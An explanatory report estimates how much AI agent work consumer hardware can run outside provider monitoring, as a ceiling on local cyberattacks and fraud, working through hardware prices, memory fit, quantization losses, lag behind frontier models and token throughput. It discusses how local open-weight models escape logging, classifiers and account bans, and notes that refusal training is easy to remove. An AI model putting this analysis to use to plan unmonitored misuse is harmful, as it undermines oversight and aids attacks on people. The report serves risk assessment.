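# How much unmonitored AI agent work consumer hardware can sustain

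## What is being estimated, and why local machines are a separate case

An AI language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Most people use such a model through a company that keeps the file on its own servers. Some developers instead publish the file, so anyone can download this open-weight model and run it at home on a gaming card or a high-memory desktop, where no company sees what it does. We have to estimate how much work such machines can do, and the upper limit this sets on cyberattacks and fraud run on them, because nobody can count it.

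Inference means running an AI model to get output from it. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email is about 400 tokens. An agent is a model run in a loop. It plans a step, uses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and continues, with no person directing each step. Every turn of the loop uses tokens, so they are a natural unit for measuring an agent's work.

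When a company serves the model, all of those tokens pass through its computers. The company can keep logs, run classifiers (programs that score text for signs of misuse) and close the accounts of people who break its rules. These measures make up provider-side monitoring. The company can also repair a safeguard after someone finds a flaw in it, or withdraw the model. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) points to OpenAI's closure of accounts that were using its models for cyberattacks, and argues that such closures make offline models more attractive to criminals.

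None of this applies to a downloaded model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers of closed models can detect and disrupt misuse, improve their safeguards, control who has access and withdraw a model, but that once the weights are out, "these options are lost permanently". People can copy the file, pass it on and run it on private systems. One safeguard, training the model to refuse harmful requests, stays with the weights, but AISI describes it as often easy to reverse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also concludes that no lab can impose a guardrail after the download.

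When a model runs on a user's own machine, no data goes back to the provider, so the provider cannot monitor how it is used. A hospital or a law firm may want such a model for that same reason, and AISI counts private hosting among the benefits of open weights, along with a stable base that no provider can change or retire. A provider that publishes a model's weights cannot offer this privacy to legitimate users and withhold it from fraudsters.

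Open-weight models are not always unmonitored. Many people use them through a hosting company, which can log activity and ban users like any other provider. AISI says only that developers cannot apply these measures *universally* once the weights are public. Running a model on a local machine avoids the measures, but it hides the agent's work only from the provider. A mail service can still see the email an agent sends through it, and a network's defenders can still see the agent's connections to that network.

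A company that serves a model can count the abuse it catches and publish the figure, but no such record exists for home machines. Puri also notes that reports of AI-assisted crime rarely disclose which model the criminals used. An estimate therefore has to start from what can still be observed: what the equipment costs, what size of model fits on it, how fast the model runs, and how often a model of that size succeeds at a task.

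### The machines and what they cost

Memory limits which models a machine can hold, so it makes sense to sort the hardware by memory. Quantization fits larger models into the same memory by storing each of a model's numbers in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB at 16 bits per number and 15 GB at four bits, not counting working memory.

Graphics cards with 16 GB of memory are the entry point. TechSpot (2026), which records the cheapest in-stock card of each type, found that US prices in August ranged from $460 for AMD's Radeon RX 9060 XT to $1,550 for Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080. Those figures are already too low. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% rise across the market in three months, and *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reports that the RTX 5080 had reached that price, twice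 its launch price, by 29 October. A buyer without a suitable computer needs one as well. At the end of November, *CyberPowerPC Gaming Desktop* (FaithfulTree9444, 2026), a post on a bargain-hunting site, listed a complete desktop with a 16 GB card for $2,236. This is a single promotional offer, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

The next class up, 24 to 32 GB, has become hard to buy. Nvidia no longer makes the 24 GB RTX 4090, and Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) listed it as out of stock at the start of the year, so buyers are mostly left with second-hand cards. The 32 GB RTX 5090 launched at $1,999. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported that it disappeared from American online shops in September, while resellers asked up to $9,500. On 15 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*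 listed it from $6,599, and two weeks later TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026) gave a price of about $6,500.

Buyers who want more than 32 GB mostly choose computers with unified memory, a single pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share, over gaming cards. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop built for running models, originally came with 128 GB. In October Nvidia added a cheaper 64 GB version, which still starts at $4,999, according to *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026). Apple's Mac Studio has the most memory, at 512 GB. *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that this version arrived on 28 October and costs $6,799 for the computer plus $15,500 for the extra memory. *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* (Pandey, 2026) reports that two 256 GB models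 cost less than one with 512 GB. Each must therefore cost under $11,150, so a 128 GB machine probably costs between $5,000 and $11,150.

The last class is the home-built rig with several graphics cards. Its price has to be estimated from the prices of its parts. Two RTX 5090s cost about $13,000 and provide 64 GB of memory. Four cost $26,000 and provide 128 GB, which is a quarter of the largest Mac Studio's memory at a higher price. The computer that holds the cards costs extra.

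The table sets the classes side by side. The prices per gigabyte are this reference's own calculation, a simple division of price by memory.

| Class | Example | US price, 2026 | Price per GB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB card, cheapest | Radeon RX 9060 XT | $460 (August) | $29 | TechSpot |
| 16 GB card, fastest | GeForce RTX 5080 | $2,000 (October) | $125 | Stockton |
| 24 GB card | GeForce RTX 4090 | mostly second-hand | – | Tom's Hardware |
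| 32 GB card | GeForce RTX 5090 | $6,500 (November) | $203 | TechSpot |
| 128 GB unified memory | DGX Spark | above $4,999, the 64 GB price | above $39 | Kampman |
| 512 GB desktop | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | $22,299 (October) | $44 | MacRumors |
| Two-card rig, 64 GB | Two RTX 5090s | $13,000, cards only | $203 | TechSpot |

Per gigabyte, the RTX 5090 costs more than four times as much as the Mac Studio, although the Mac's price includes a whole computer. People pay the difference for speed. The prices in the table also reflect a memory shortage. TechSpot found that much of the dollar increase on Nvidia's cards tracks the amount of memory they carry, and TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculates that Apple's upgrade costs about 3.9 times more per gigabyte than the same upgrade did in 2025. The component that matters most for running large models has therefore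 become the most expensive. This slows new purchases but doesn't affect the machines people already own.

### The chain of the estimate

Getting from a machine to an amount of work takes six links. Some model must fit in the machine's memory. That model runs at a certain speed, in tokens per second. A task consumes a certain number of tokens per attempt, and only a share of attempts succeed. Then come the hours the machine runs and the number of machines. Once a model fits, the rest is multiplication and one division:

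*completed tasks = machines × seconds of running × tokens per second ÷ tokens per attempt × success rate*

In an example with invented figures, a machine processes 50 tokens per second, or 4.32 million a day. If each attempt at a task takes a million tokens, the machine can make a little over four attempts a day. If one in four succeeds, it completes about one task a day.

Tokens per attempt is the least familiar of these quantities and can vary the most. In its tests of cyber skills, AISI allowed models up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a short task and up to 100 million at a long one. At the speed in the example, using the full budget would take fourteen hours for the short task and more than three weeks for the long one.

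The figures in a calculation of this form depend on one another. A larger model usually succeeds more often, but it needs a more expensive machine and tends to run more slowly. Combining the speed of a small model with the success rate of a large one gives an estimate that no machine can reach, so all the figures have to come from the same model on the same hardware.

Errors in the inputs also limit the estimate's precision. If each of the five numbers in the formula could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be off by a factor of 32 when all five errors push it the same way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is nearer a factor of five (two to the power of the square root of five). An estimate like this is precise enough to distinguish one task a day from a thousand, but not one from three.

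### Ceiling, misuse and harm

Assuming the machine runs day and night, the formula gives a capacity ceiling, which is the most work the hardware could do if computation were the only limit. The ceiling is not a forecast of crime or a measure of damage, though people often read such numbers that way.

Expected misuse is the part of that capacity that people will turn to harmful ends. Suppose a million people own the machine in the example, so the ceiling is roughly a million completed tasks a day. If one owner in ten thousand is a criminal who uses the machine for crime one hour a day, expected misuse is about four tasks a day. These figures are invented too, but the difference between the ceiling and expected misuse comes entirely from facts about people, which hardware benchmarks don't measure.

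Harm is a further step, measured in money lost, services interrupted and people hurt. It need not shrink in proportion to the amount of work. A single intrusion into a hospital's network may do far more damage than ten thousand fraudulent messages that nobody answers. Puri encounters this problem with disinformation, where a campaign might consist of a thousand posts or a million and the count alone is a poor measure of the effect on society. The harm a local model adds also depends on what would have happened without it. If a fraudster would otherwise have hired people to write the same messages, the model adds only the harm beyond what they would have caused.

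It is easy to confuse how much work hardware can run with what criminals can do with it. *Small models, big threats* says in its abstract that nearly all the campaigns it studied "can easily be executed on consumer-grade hardware", which reads like a claim about what criminals could do right away. In the body of the paper, Puri is more cautious, saying that the campaigns "could in theory" run on such devices and that it is not yet fully proven that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry them out. The simulation supports this more cautious claim, which is about capacity.

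A ceiling is worth calculating even though it may be thousands of times higher than the amount of work that actually happens. If the ceiling is low enough, there is no need to study owners' intentions. This would be the case if the best home machine could complete only one serious intrusion a year. A high ceiling shows that computation is not the bottleneck. If one card could write more scam messages in a day than a gang could follow up in a year, halving its speed would change nothing, and a government would do better to look at banks and phone companies than at graphics cards. Ceilings can also be compared with each other. If the next generation of models doubles the ceiling and the share of owners who misuse their machines stays the same, misuse will double too, provided computation was the limiting factor.

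A high ceiling is of little use to a policymaker who wants to know how much crime to expect next year. If the limit is a thousand times the present level, crime could stay the same, double or rise a hundredfold without reaching it. The ceiling also doesn't help separate criminals from everyone else. Puri found that ordinary business and research uses of AI need more computation than any of the harmful campaigns in the study, so a hardware restriction tight enough to stop the campaigns would stop the ordinary work first.

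Finally, the ceiling may not be a true maximum, because it relies on success rates measured in tests. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so success is easier there than against a well-guarded company. That is acceptable for an upper limit, since it makes the estimate too high. But AISI also says that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance, and this could make the ceiling too low. Any such number therefore holds only for a particular model run in a particular way, and a better method of running the same model file on the same card can raise it without anyone buying new hardware.

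## Step one: which models fit on which machines

The estimate starts with memory, and the weights usually take up most of it. The rest goes to working space for the calculation and to the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for text it has already read. The size of the weights follows from two numbers:

*weights in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. A model with 27 billion parameters, a common size for home use, needs 54 GB at 16 bits, the precision at which developers usually publish models. It needs 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. No single gaming card in the price table above can hold the 16-bit version, but a 24 GB card can hold the 4-bit one. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown* (2026) lists GLM-5, a far larger model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at 744 billion parameters, which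 need 1,488 GB at 16 bits and 372 GB at 4 bits.

Real files are somewhat bigger than this because a 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of numbers. One 16-bit factor for every 32 numbers adds half a bit to each, which raises the 27-billion-parameter model from 13.5 to 15.2 GB. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested four open-weight models on recent Nvidia gaming cards. Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, cut total memory use by about half compared with 16 bits, less than the three quarters that the formula alone would give. At 16 bits, Google's Gemma3-27B did not fit on any configuration they tested, the largest of which had two cards with 64 GB between them.

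Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These active parameters affect speed, but the machine has to store all the parameters because the next token may need different ones. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters per token, but storing the whole model takes about 20 times as much memory as storing those 40 billion.

Even the total parameter count can be ambiguous. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026 with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a launch report from a Chinese technology outlet, says that the model runs in 18 GB of memory, which agrees with the formula (17.5 GB at 4 bits). But the Qwen team's download page lists 57 billion parameters. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) attributes the difference to lookup tables for short runs of words (about 20 billion) and a component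 that predicts several tokens at once (2 billion). All 57 billion would take 28.5 GB at 4 bits, so the 18 GB figure is probably for a setup that keeps the lookup tables in the computer's ordinary memory or leaves some parts out.

### How the KV cache grows

A model uses the earlier text to write each new token. To avoid reprocessing that text each time, the software saves two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. This cache grows with each token the agent reads or writes, and an agent reads a lot, since every web page and error message goes into its context (the text it is working from).

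Qwen3.8-27B makes a good worked example because Qwen publishes its architecture. The model has 64 layers, but only 16 of them use full attention, the mechanism that needs a growing cache. Each of the 16 stores keys and values for four heads, with 256 numbers per head. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, one token takes:

*2 (key and value) × 16 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes*

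By our calculation, an agent with 32,768 tokens of context needs 2.1 GB of cache. At the model's full native context of 262,144 tokens, it needs 17.2 GB, which is more than the 4-bit weights take up. The other 48 layers store a fixed-size summary of roughly 0.1 GB per agent. If all 64 layers used full attention, the cache would be four times as large, or 69 GB for one agent at full context.

Several agents can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a cache for its own context, so memory limits how many can run at once, even if the machine is fast enough to run more. Eight agents with 32,768 tokens each need as much cache as one agent with 262,144. If the weights take 15.2 GB and working space takes 2 GB per card, a 24 GB card has 6.8 GB left, enough for about three agents at 32,768 tokens each. A 32 GB card has room for six, and a machine with two 32 GB cards has room for about twenty.

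Users can also quantize the cache. An 8-bit cache takes half the space, and Knoop and Holtmann cite evaluations in which models using one kept more than 99% of the original accuracy on standard tests. In their own experiments, it let 16 GB cards handle contexts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with the smaller models. They used it only where the model would not otherwise have fitted.

Context also affects which test scores apply to a home machine. Qwen ran several of its coding tests with a context window of 256,000 tokens. With 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, one agent that filled this window would need about 34 GB, slightly too much for an RTX 5090. An 8-bit cache reduces the total to about 26 GB, which fits on the RTX 5090 but not on a 24 GB card. Many tasks never fill the window, so the smaller card may often do just as well. On the longest tasks, though, it has to run the model with a shorter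 context than Qwen used for the published scores.

### What each class of machine can hold

If a quarter of a machine's memory goes to scaling factors, cache and working space, each gigabyte of total memory can hold 1.5 billion parameters at 4 bits, or half as many at 8 bits. The table applies this rule to the machines priced earlier. The limits are this report's own calculations, and users who need long contexts or many agents should expect to fit smaller models.

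| Machine | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Largest model at 8 bits | Example at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range gaming card | 16 GB | 24 billion | 12 billion | GPT-OSS-20B |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 36 billion | 18 billion | Qwen3.8-27B |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 48 billion | 24 billion | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
| Two RTX 5090s | 64 GB | 96 billion | 48 billion | Qwen3.8-27B, with about twenty agents |
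| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 192 billion | 96 billion | a model of 124 billion parameters |
| Largest Mac Studio | 512 GB | 768 billion | 384 billion | GLM-5 |

A 16 GB card is slightly too small for a 27-billion-parameter model, the most popular size. At 4 bits, the model's weights and scaling factors leave less than 1 GB for everything else. Knoop and Holtmann ran GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, on a single 16 GB card with short prompts. They report using two such cards for Gemma3-12B, and their summary table has no single-card result for it. This suggests that the allowance of a quarter is too small when a card serves several long requests at once.

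Cards with 24 to 32 GB best suit models with 27 to 35 billion parameters, and developers now design models for these cards. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August as a model that can run on one computer (Dent, 2026, *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*). *The Term "Local LLM" Bundles Two Markets into One*, an essay by a developer who runs Qwen3.8-27B at home on two RTX 5090s, lists that model's requirement as 24 GB. It also prices a complete used computer that can run a 27-billion-parameter model at $1,300 to $1,800, well below the cost of a new RTX 5090 alone.

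A machine with more memory does not always run a better model. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, on which 智东西 reports a score of 25 for Qwen4-35B-A3B. That is the highest score of any model below 150 billion parameters, including Ling-3.2-air, which has 124 billion and scores 23. A 128 GB desktop can run models several times larger than an RTX 5090 can, but by this measure its owner gains little from doing so. The additional memory is more useful for running the same model at higher precision, with longer contexts or with more agents.

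The next real step up is the 512 GB Mac Studio, the only machine in the table that can hold GLM-5 at 4 bits. It would have 140 GB to spare, or about 94 GB after counting scaling factors. A 256 GB desktop would have to store GLM-5 at fewer than 2.75 bits per parameter, even with nothing else in memory. Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing services, lists the similar GLM-5.2 as needing eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors at 8 bits, or four at 4 bits. The $22,299 Mac can therefore hold a model that companies normally serve from a rack, but we can't tell from this how fast the model would run.

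### What quantization costs in quality

Almost every example in the table depends on 4-bit storage, so the estimate must account for its effect on the model's work. Knoop and Holtmann measured the loss in accuracy by giving the same model the same tests at 16 and 4 bits. They used MMLU, which covers knowledge in 57 subjects; GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems; and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. For Gemma3-12B they also tried W4A16, a format that stores the weights at 4 bits but keeps intermediate results at 16. The table gives the share of correct answers.

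| Model | Test | 16 bits | 4 bits, NVFP4 | 4 bits, W4A16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.773 | 0.751 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.890 | 0.871 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | HellaSwag | 0.749 | 0.729 | – |
| Gemma3-12B | MMLU | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.590 |
| Gemma3-12B | GSM8K | 0.825 | 0.789 | 0.820 |
| Gemma3-12B | HellaSwag | 0.401 | 0.380 | 0.394 |

Qwen3-8B loses about two percentage points on each test. Gemma3-12B loses up to four with NVFP4 but less than half a point on mathematics with W4A16, so the choice of format can matter more than the number of bits. These models are also small by current standards, and Knoop and Holtmann set out to use only formats that lower scores by no more than two to four points.

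A loss of two points on single questions could become serious in an agent that takes many steps. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time at 16 bits and 98% at 4 bits, and one failed step ruins the task. The agent would then complete a 50-step task 61% of the time at 16 bits and 36% at 4 bits. These figures are invented, and it is harsh to assume that an agent can't recover from a mistake. Experiments can test whether agents do recover.

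Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran Gemma and Qwen models as customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each agent had to resolve requests by talking to a simulated customer and using software tools, with 456 conversations per setting. The final score did not change significantly in any of the ten combinations of model and subject area, but one model became much less reliable at individual steps. On telephone-company tasks, Gemma-4-31B tried to use tools it did not have in 19.5% of its tool calls at 16 bits and 38.3% at 4 bits.

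Its score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results allowing only two, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Qwen-3.6-27B, which rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, showed no significant change at 4. None of the models got significantly worse at 8 bits. The damage from quantization therefore depends on the model's existing weaknesses and on how many failures the task allows. A fraud or intrusion attempt that fails after one wrong move would be closer to the allowance of two than to ten.

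Other experiments also don't give a single correction factor. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on twenty tasks in which tools temporarily failed. The 8-bit version of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored anywhere from 50 points worse to 35 points better than the 4-bit version, depending on the prompt. Much of that spread may be noise because there were so few tasks, but it is a good reason to distrust any precise figure from one set-up.

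There is more agreement about how far quantization can go. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish, from 8 bits down to 2. Performance did not decline steadily, and one model with 11 billion parameters still did surprisingly well at 3 bits, but all three collapsed below that. If this holds for larger models, the easiest way to fit a model onto a small machine, quantizing it further, stops working below 3 bits. A 27-billion-parameter model could still run on a 16 GB card at 3 bits, where its weights take about 10 GB, but GLM-5 would need fewer than 3 bits to fit on a 256 GB desktop.

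These tests are all fairly short. The telephone-company conversations typically took about 16 turns, while AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single long cyber task. Reports from users suggest there may be problems on longer work. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes endless loops and invented facts in local Qwen models, mostly after quantization to fit a consumer card, and still doesn't trust them unsupervised. This is the experience of one small software company, which Ellis runs, and not a controlled comparison. Such comparisons are hard to make for the largest models. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports worse results from a 4-bit GLM-5.2 than from Anthropic's Claude Opus, but does not establish how much of the difference comes from quantization, because running a 16-bit copy of GLM-5.2 would have needed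 more than eight data-centre processors.

The estimate therefore uses success rates measured on the quantized model where they exist. Where only a 16-bit measurement is available, the estimate treats it as an upper value for the 4-bit copy. The error is probably a few percentage points on short tasks that tolerate mistakes, and is unknown on long ones.

### How far single-card models trail the frontier

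In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the models that fit on one top gaming card lag 6 to 12 months behind the best models. The lag is how long a small open-weight model took to match a score after a leading closed model first reached it. Epoch measured it on GPQA Diamond's science questions, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

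In Epoch's data, for example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, so the small model was about seven months behind on that test.

Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Quantization could lengthen it further. The largest models on Epoch's list have about 33 billion parameters and need 66 GB at 16 bits, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. If their scores come from unquantized copies, the quantized version that fits on the card is probably a little worse.

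Epoch's data stop in August 2025, and the models have improved a lot since then. On DeepSWE 1.1, a test of software engineering, Qwen3.8-27B scores 42.2%, while Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, scores 13.3%. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Qwen3.8-27B was available by August, and it beats Opus 4.6 on five of the nine text benchmarks for which Qwen gives both scores. That would put it about six months behind, at the short end of Epoch's range. But these are Qwen's own results, and Qwen designed two of the five tests on which its model scored higher.

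Qwen3.8-27B's largest loss to Opus 4.6 is on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, where it scores 30.8% and Opus 4.6 scores 40.0%. One explanation, from the essay on local models, is that training can compress reasoning skills into a small model, but obscure facts need storage space and so depend on the number of parameters. An agent working alone has no person to supply the facts it lacks.

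As of early December 2026, Qwen4-35B-A3B is the strongest model that fits on one card, at least by the Artificial Analysis index. It scores 25 points, while Qwen3.8-27B, Nanbeige4.3-33B and Inkling 2 Mini (a 26-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines) score 20 each. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scores 28. These scores can't be compared with those in Epoch's tables, where a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had 53 points in July 2025, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in the index.

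Models that rank higher on benchmarks don't always do better on real work. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks. In the first independent test on real coding work, it did worse than Qwen because it read the code but didn't edit any files. An agent that does this uses tokens without completing the task.

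The gap between public and private test results roughly shows the size of this effect. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers can't tune for. Adding the difference of about four months to the six months implied by Qwen's results gives a lag of about ten months for a single-card model. This is the report's own rough estimate, and it assumes that small models gain at least as much as large ones from tuning for public benchmarks. It falls within the range Epoch found in 2025.

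### The best open model is not the best local model

Larger open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the same kind of look-back to Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds that the most capable open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

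No machine in the table could hold a model of this size, although people often read such results as a measure of what anyone can run at home. Yotta Labs lists the earlier Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and says it needs at least 64 data-centre processors. At 4 bits, its weights alone would take 1,400 GB, equal to the memory of 44 RTX 5090s or nearly three of the largest Mac Studios. The RTX 5090s would cost about $286,000 at November's price.

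Usage statistics can cause the same confusion. The essay on local models reports that Chinese open-weight models processed 40.48 trillion tokens in one week of August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. All of that work ran on the hosts' hardware. The figure shows that open-weight models are popular, but it is weak evidence of how much work people do on their own machines.

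An estimate that gives a gaming card the success rate of the best open-weight model therefore overstates what the card can do. On the figures above, that model is about three months behind the frontier, while the best model that fits on the card is closer to ten months behind. The mistake is easy to make because evaluators mostly test the largest models. AISI's study of cyber skills, for instance, covers the leading open-weight models. An estimate for a 24 or 32 GB card should use a model like Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen4-35B-A3B. Among consumer machines, GLM-5's results apply only to a 512 GB desktop, and Kimi's don't apply to any.

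## Step two: how fast they run

Once a model fits in memory, its speed depends on how quickly the machine can move numbers out of memory and how quickly it can do arithmetic with them. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, the stage in which the model processes the agent's input in parallel. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before, and memory speed is the limit. One machine can therefore process input quickly and write output slowly, while another does the opposite.

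### The bandwidth limit on writing

For every token it writes, a machine has to fetch all of the model's active weights from memory once. Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, is the rate at which it can do this, and it sets an upper limit on the speed of a single stream of text:

*tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes of active weights*

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that takes up 38 GB at 4 bits. An Apple M4 Max chip that reads 400 GB per second can read those weights 10.5 times a second, so it can write at most 10.5 tokens per second. An RTX 5090 reads 1,800 GB per second. With a 15 GB model, about the size of a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, it can write at most 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words, per second.

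The machine also has to fetch the KV cache for each new token, so an agent slows down as its context grows. Qwen3.8-27B takes 15.2 GB at 4 bits per weight, including its scaling factors. By our calculation, its limit on an RTX 5090 is 118 tokens per second with an empty context and 104 with 32,768 tokens of context. At the full 262,144 tokens, with an 8-bit cache, the limit is 76 tokens per second.

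Comparisons between machines support the formula. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* found that AMD's small desktop and Nvidia's DGX Spark performed about equally, and attributes this to their similar bandwidth. Tom's Hardware compared an M4 Max, which has 546 GB per second of bandwidth, with the Spark's GB10 chip and AMD's Strix Halo, which it lists at 273 GB per second each. Running Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the M4 Max generated text faster than both at every context length. The reviewers warn, though, that bandwidth alone doesn't determine actual performance.

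An experiment with power limits also suggests that the processors spend much of their time waiting for memory. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits on two RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, which generated about 48 tokens per second for a single request and drew about 420 W each. Capping the cards at 400 W did not reduce their speed, but capping them at 300 W cut it by a factor of 3.1. The evidence is modest because 400 W is only slightly less than the cards were already using.

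Speculative decoding can get around the limit. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single read of the weights can yield several tokens. Vinjam and Narukulla cite gains of two to three times. Some newer models have a built-in component that guesses the tokens, a method called multi-token prediction. The gain depends on how often the guesses are right, so it varies with the text. The formula therefore gives the maximum rate at which a machine can read the weights, which is the maximum number of tokens per second only when each read produces one token.

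### The arithmetic limit on reading

Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. A 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 54 billion operations per token, whether it is processing input or generating output. In prefill, the machine uses each parameter it fetches for thousands of input tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic rather than fetching.

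The DGX Spark does 100 trillion operations per second and reads 273 GB per second from memory, while Apple's M3 Ultra chip does 26 trillion and reads 819 GB (Willison, 2025). We calculated all the values in the table from these peak specifications, for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits running an agent that reads 8,192 new tokens and writes 512. Real machines will be slower.

| | DGX Spark | M3 Ultra |
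|---|---|---|
| Reading limit, tokens per second | 1,850 | 480 |
| Writing limit, tokens per second | 18 | 54 |
| Time to read 8,192 tokens | 4.4 s | 17.0 s |
| Time to write 512 tokens | 28.5 s | 9.5 s |
| Total | 32.9 s | 26.5 s |

The Mac finishes first here, although it takes almost four times as long to read the input. The order reverses once the agent reads more than about 24 new tokens for each one it writes, which might well happen when it reads web pages or program files. When Tom's Hardware timed a job on both machines, the GB10 finished much sooner than the M4 Max and used less energy, despite writing more slowly. According to Willison, the developer EXO combined the two kinds of machine, using a Spark to process the input and send the cache over a network cable to a Mac, which wrote the output.

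Reviews and online forums mostly quote writing speed. That figure can be misleading for agents, because two machines with the same writing speed may take very different amounts of time to finish the same task.

### Why mixtures of experts are faster than their size suggests

For each token, the machine reads only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model from memory. GLM-5 takes about 419 GB at 4 bits with scaling factors, but its 40 billion active parameters take only 22.5 GB. A 512 GB Mac Studio has a bandwidth of 1,200 GB per second, which limits it to about 53 tokens per second. If it had to read the whole model for each token, the limit would be fewer than three tokens per second. By this calculation, the largest Mac can run a model of data-centre size at a usable speed, at least for one agent with a short context.

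The same effect helps small machines. Knoop and Holtmann tested three models on one RTX 5090, each with four requests at a time and 8,000 tokens of input per request. GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture of experts, generated 320 tokens per second across the four requests. Gemma3-12B, which is little more than half the size but uses all its parameters for every token, generated 206, and Gemma3-27B generated 112.

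The formula overestimates speed for models with very few active parameters. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token, or about 1.7 GB, so an RTX 5090 could in theory write more than 1,000 tokens per second. At that speed each token takes less than a millisecond, and delays that hardly matter for other models, such as starting each small calculation on the card, take up much of the time. RigBase's *Apple M5 Max 48GB (40c, oMLX oQ4e + Lightning MTP)* (2026), a community measurement, lists 177 tokens per second for Ornith 1.5, which also has 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active. That is with multi-token prediction switched on, while the older M4 Max has a calculated limit of 323 without multi-token prediction.

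### How batching raises the total

A machine that runs one agent fetches billions of weights to produce each token. If it runs six agents, it can fetch the weights once and use them to produce the next token for all six. This is called batching, and it makes the machine's total throughput much higher than that of any one agent.

The caches set a limit to the gain, because the machine has to read every agent's cache at each step:

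*total tokens per second = agents × bandwidth ÷ (weights + agents × cache per agent)*

With Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090 and 32,768 tokens of context, each agent's cache takes 2.1 GB. One agent can write up to 104 tokens per second, and six agents, the most that fit in memory, can write a combined 385. Six agents together therefore write 3.7 times as much as one, and each runs at about 60% of the speed it would have alone. With short contexts, the caches are small and the total speed grows almost in proportion to the number of agents.

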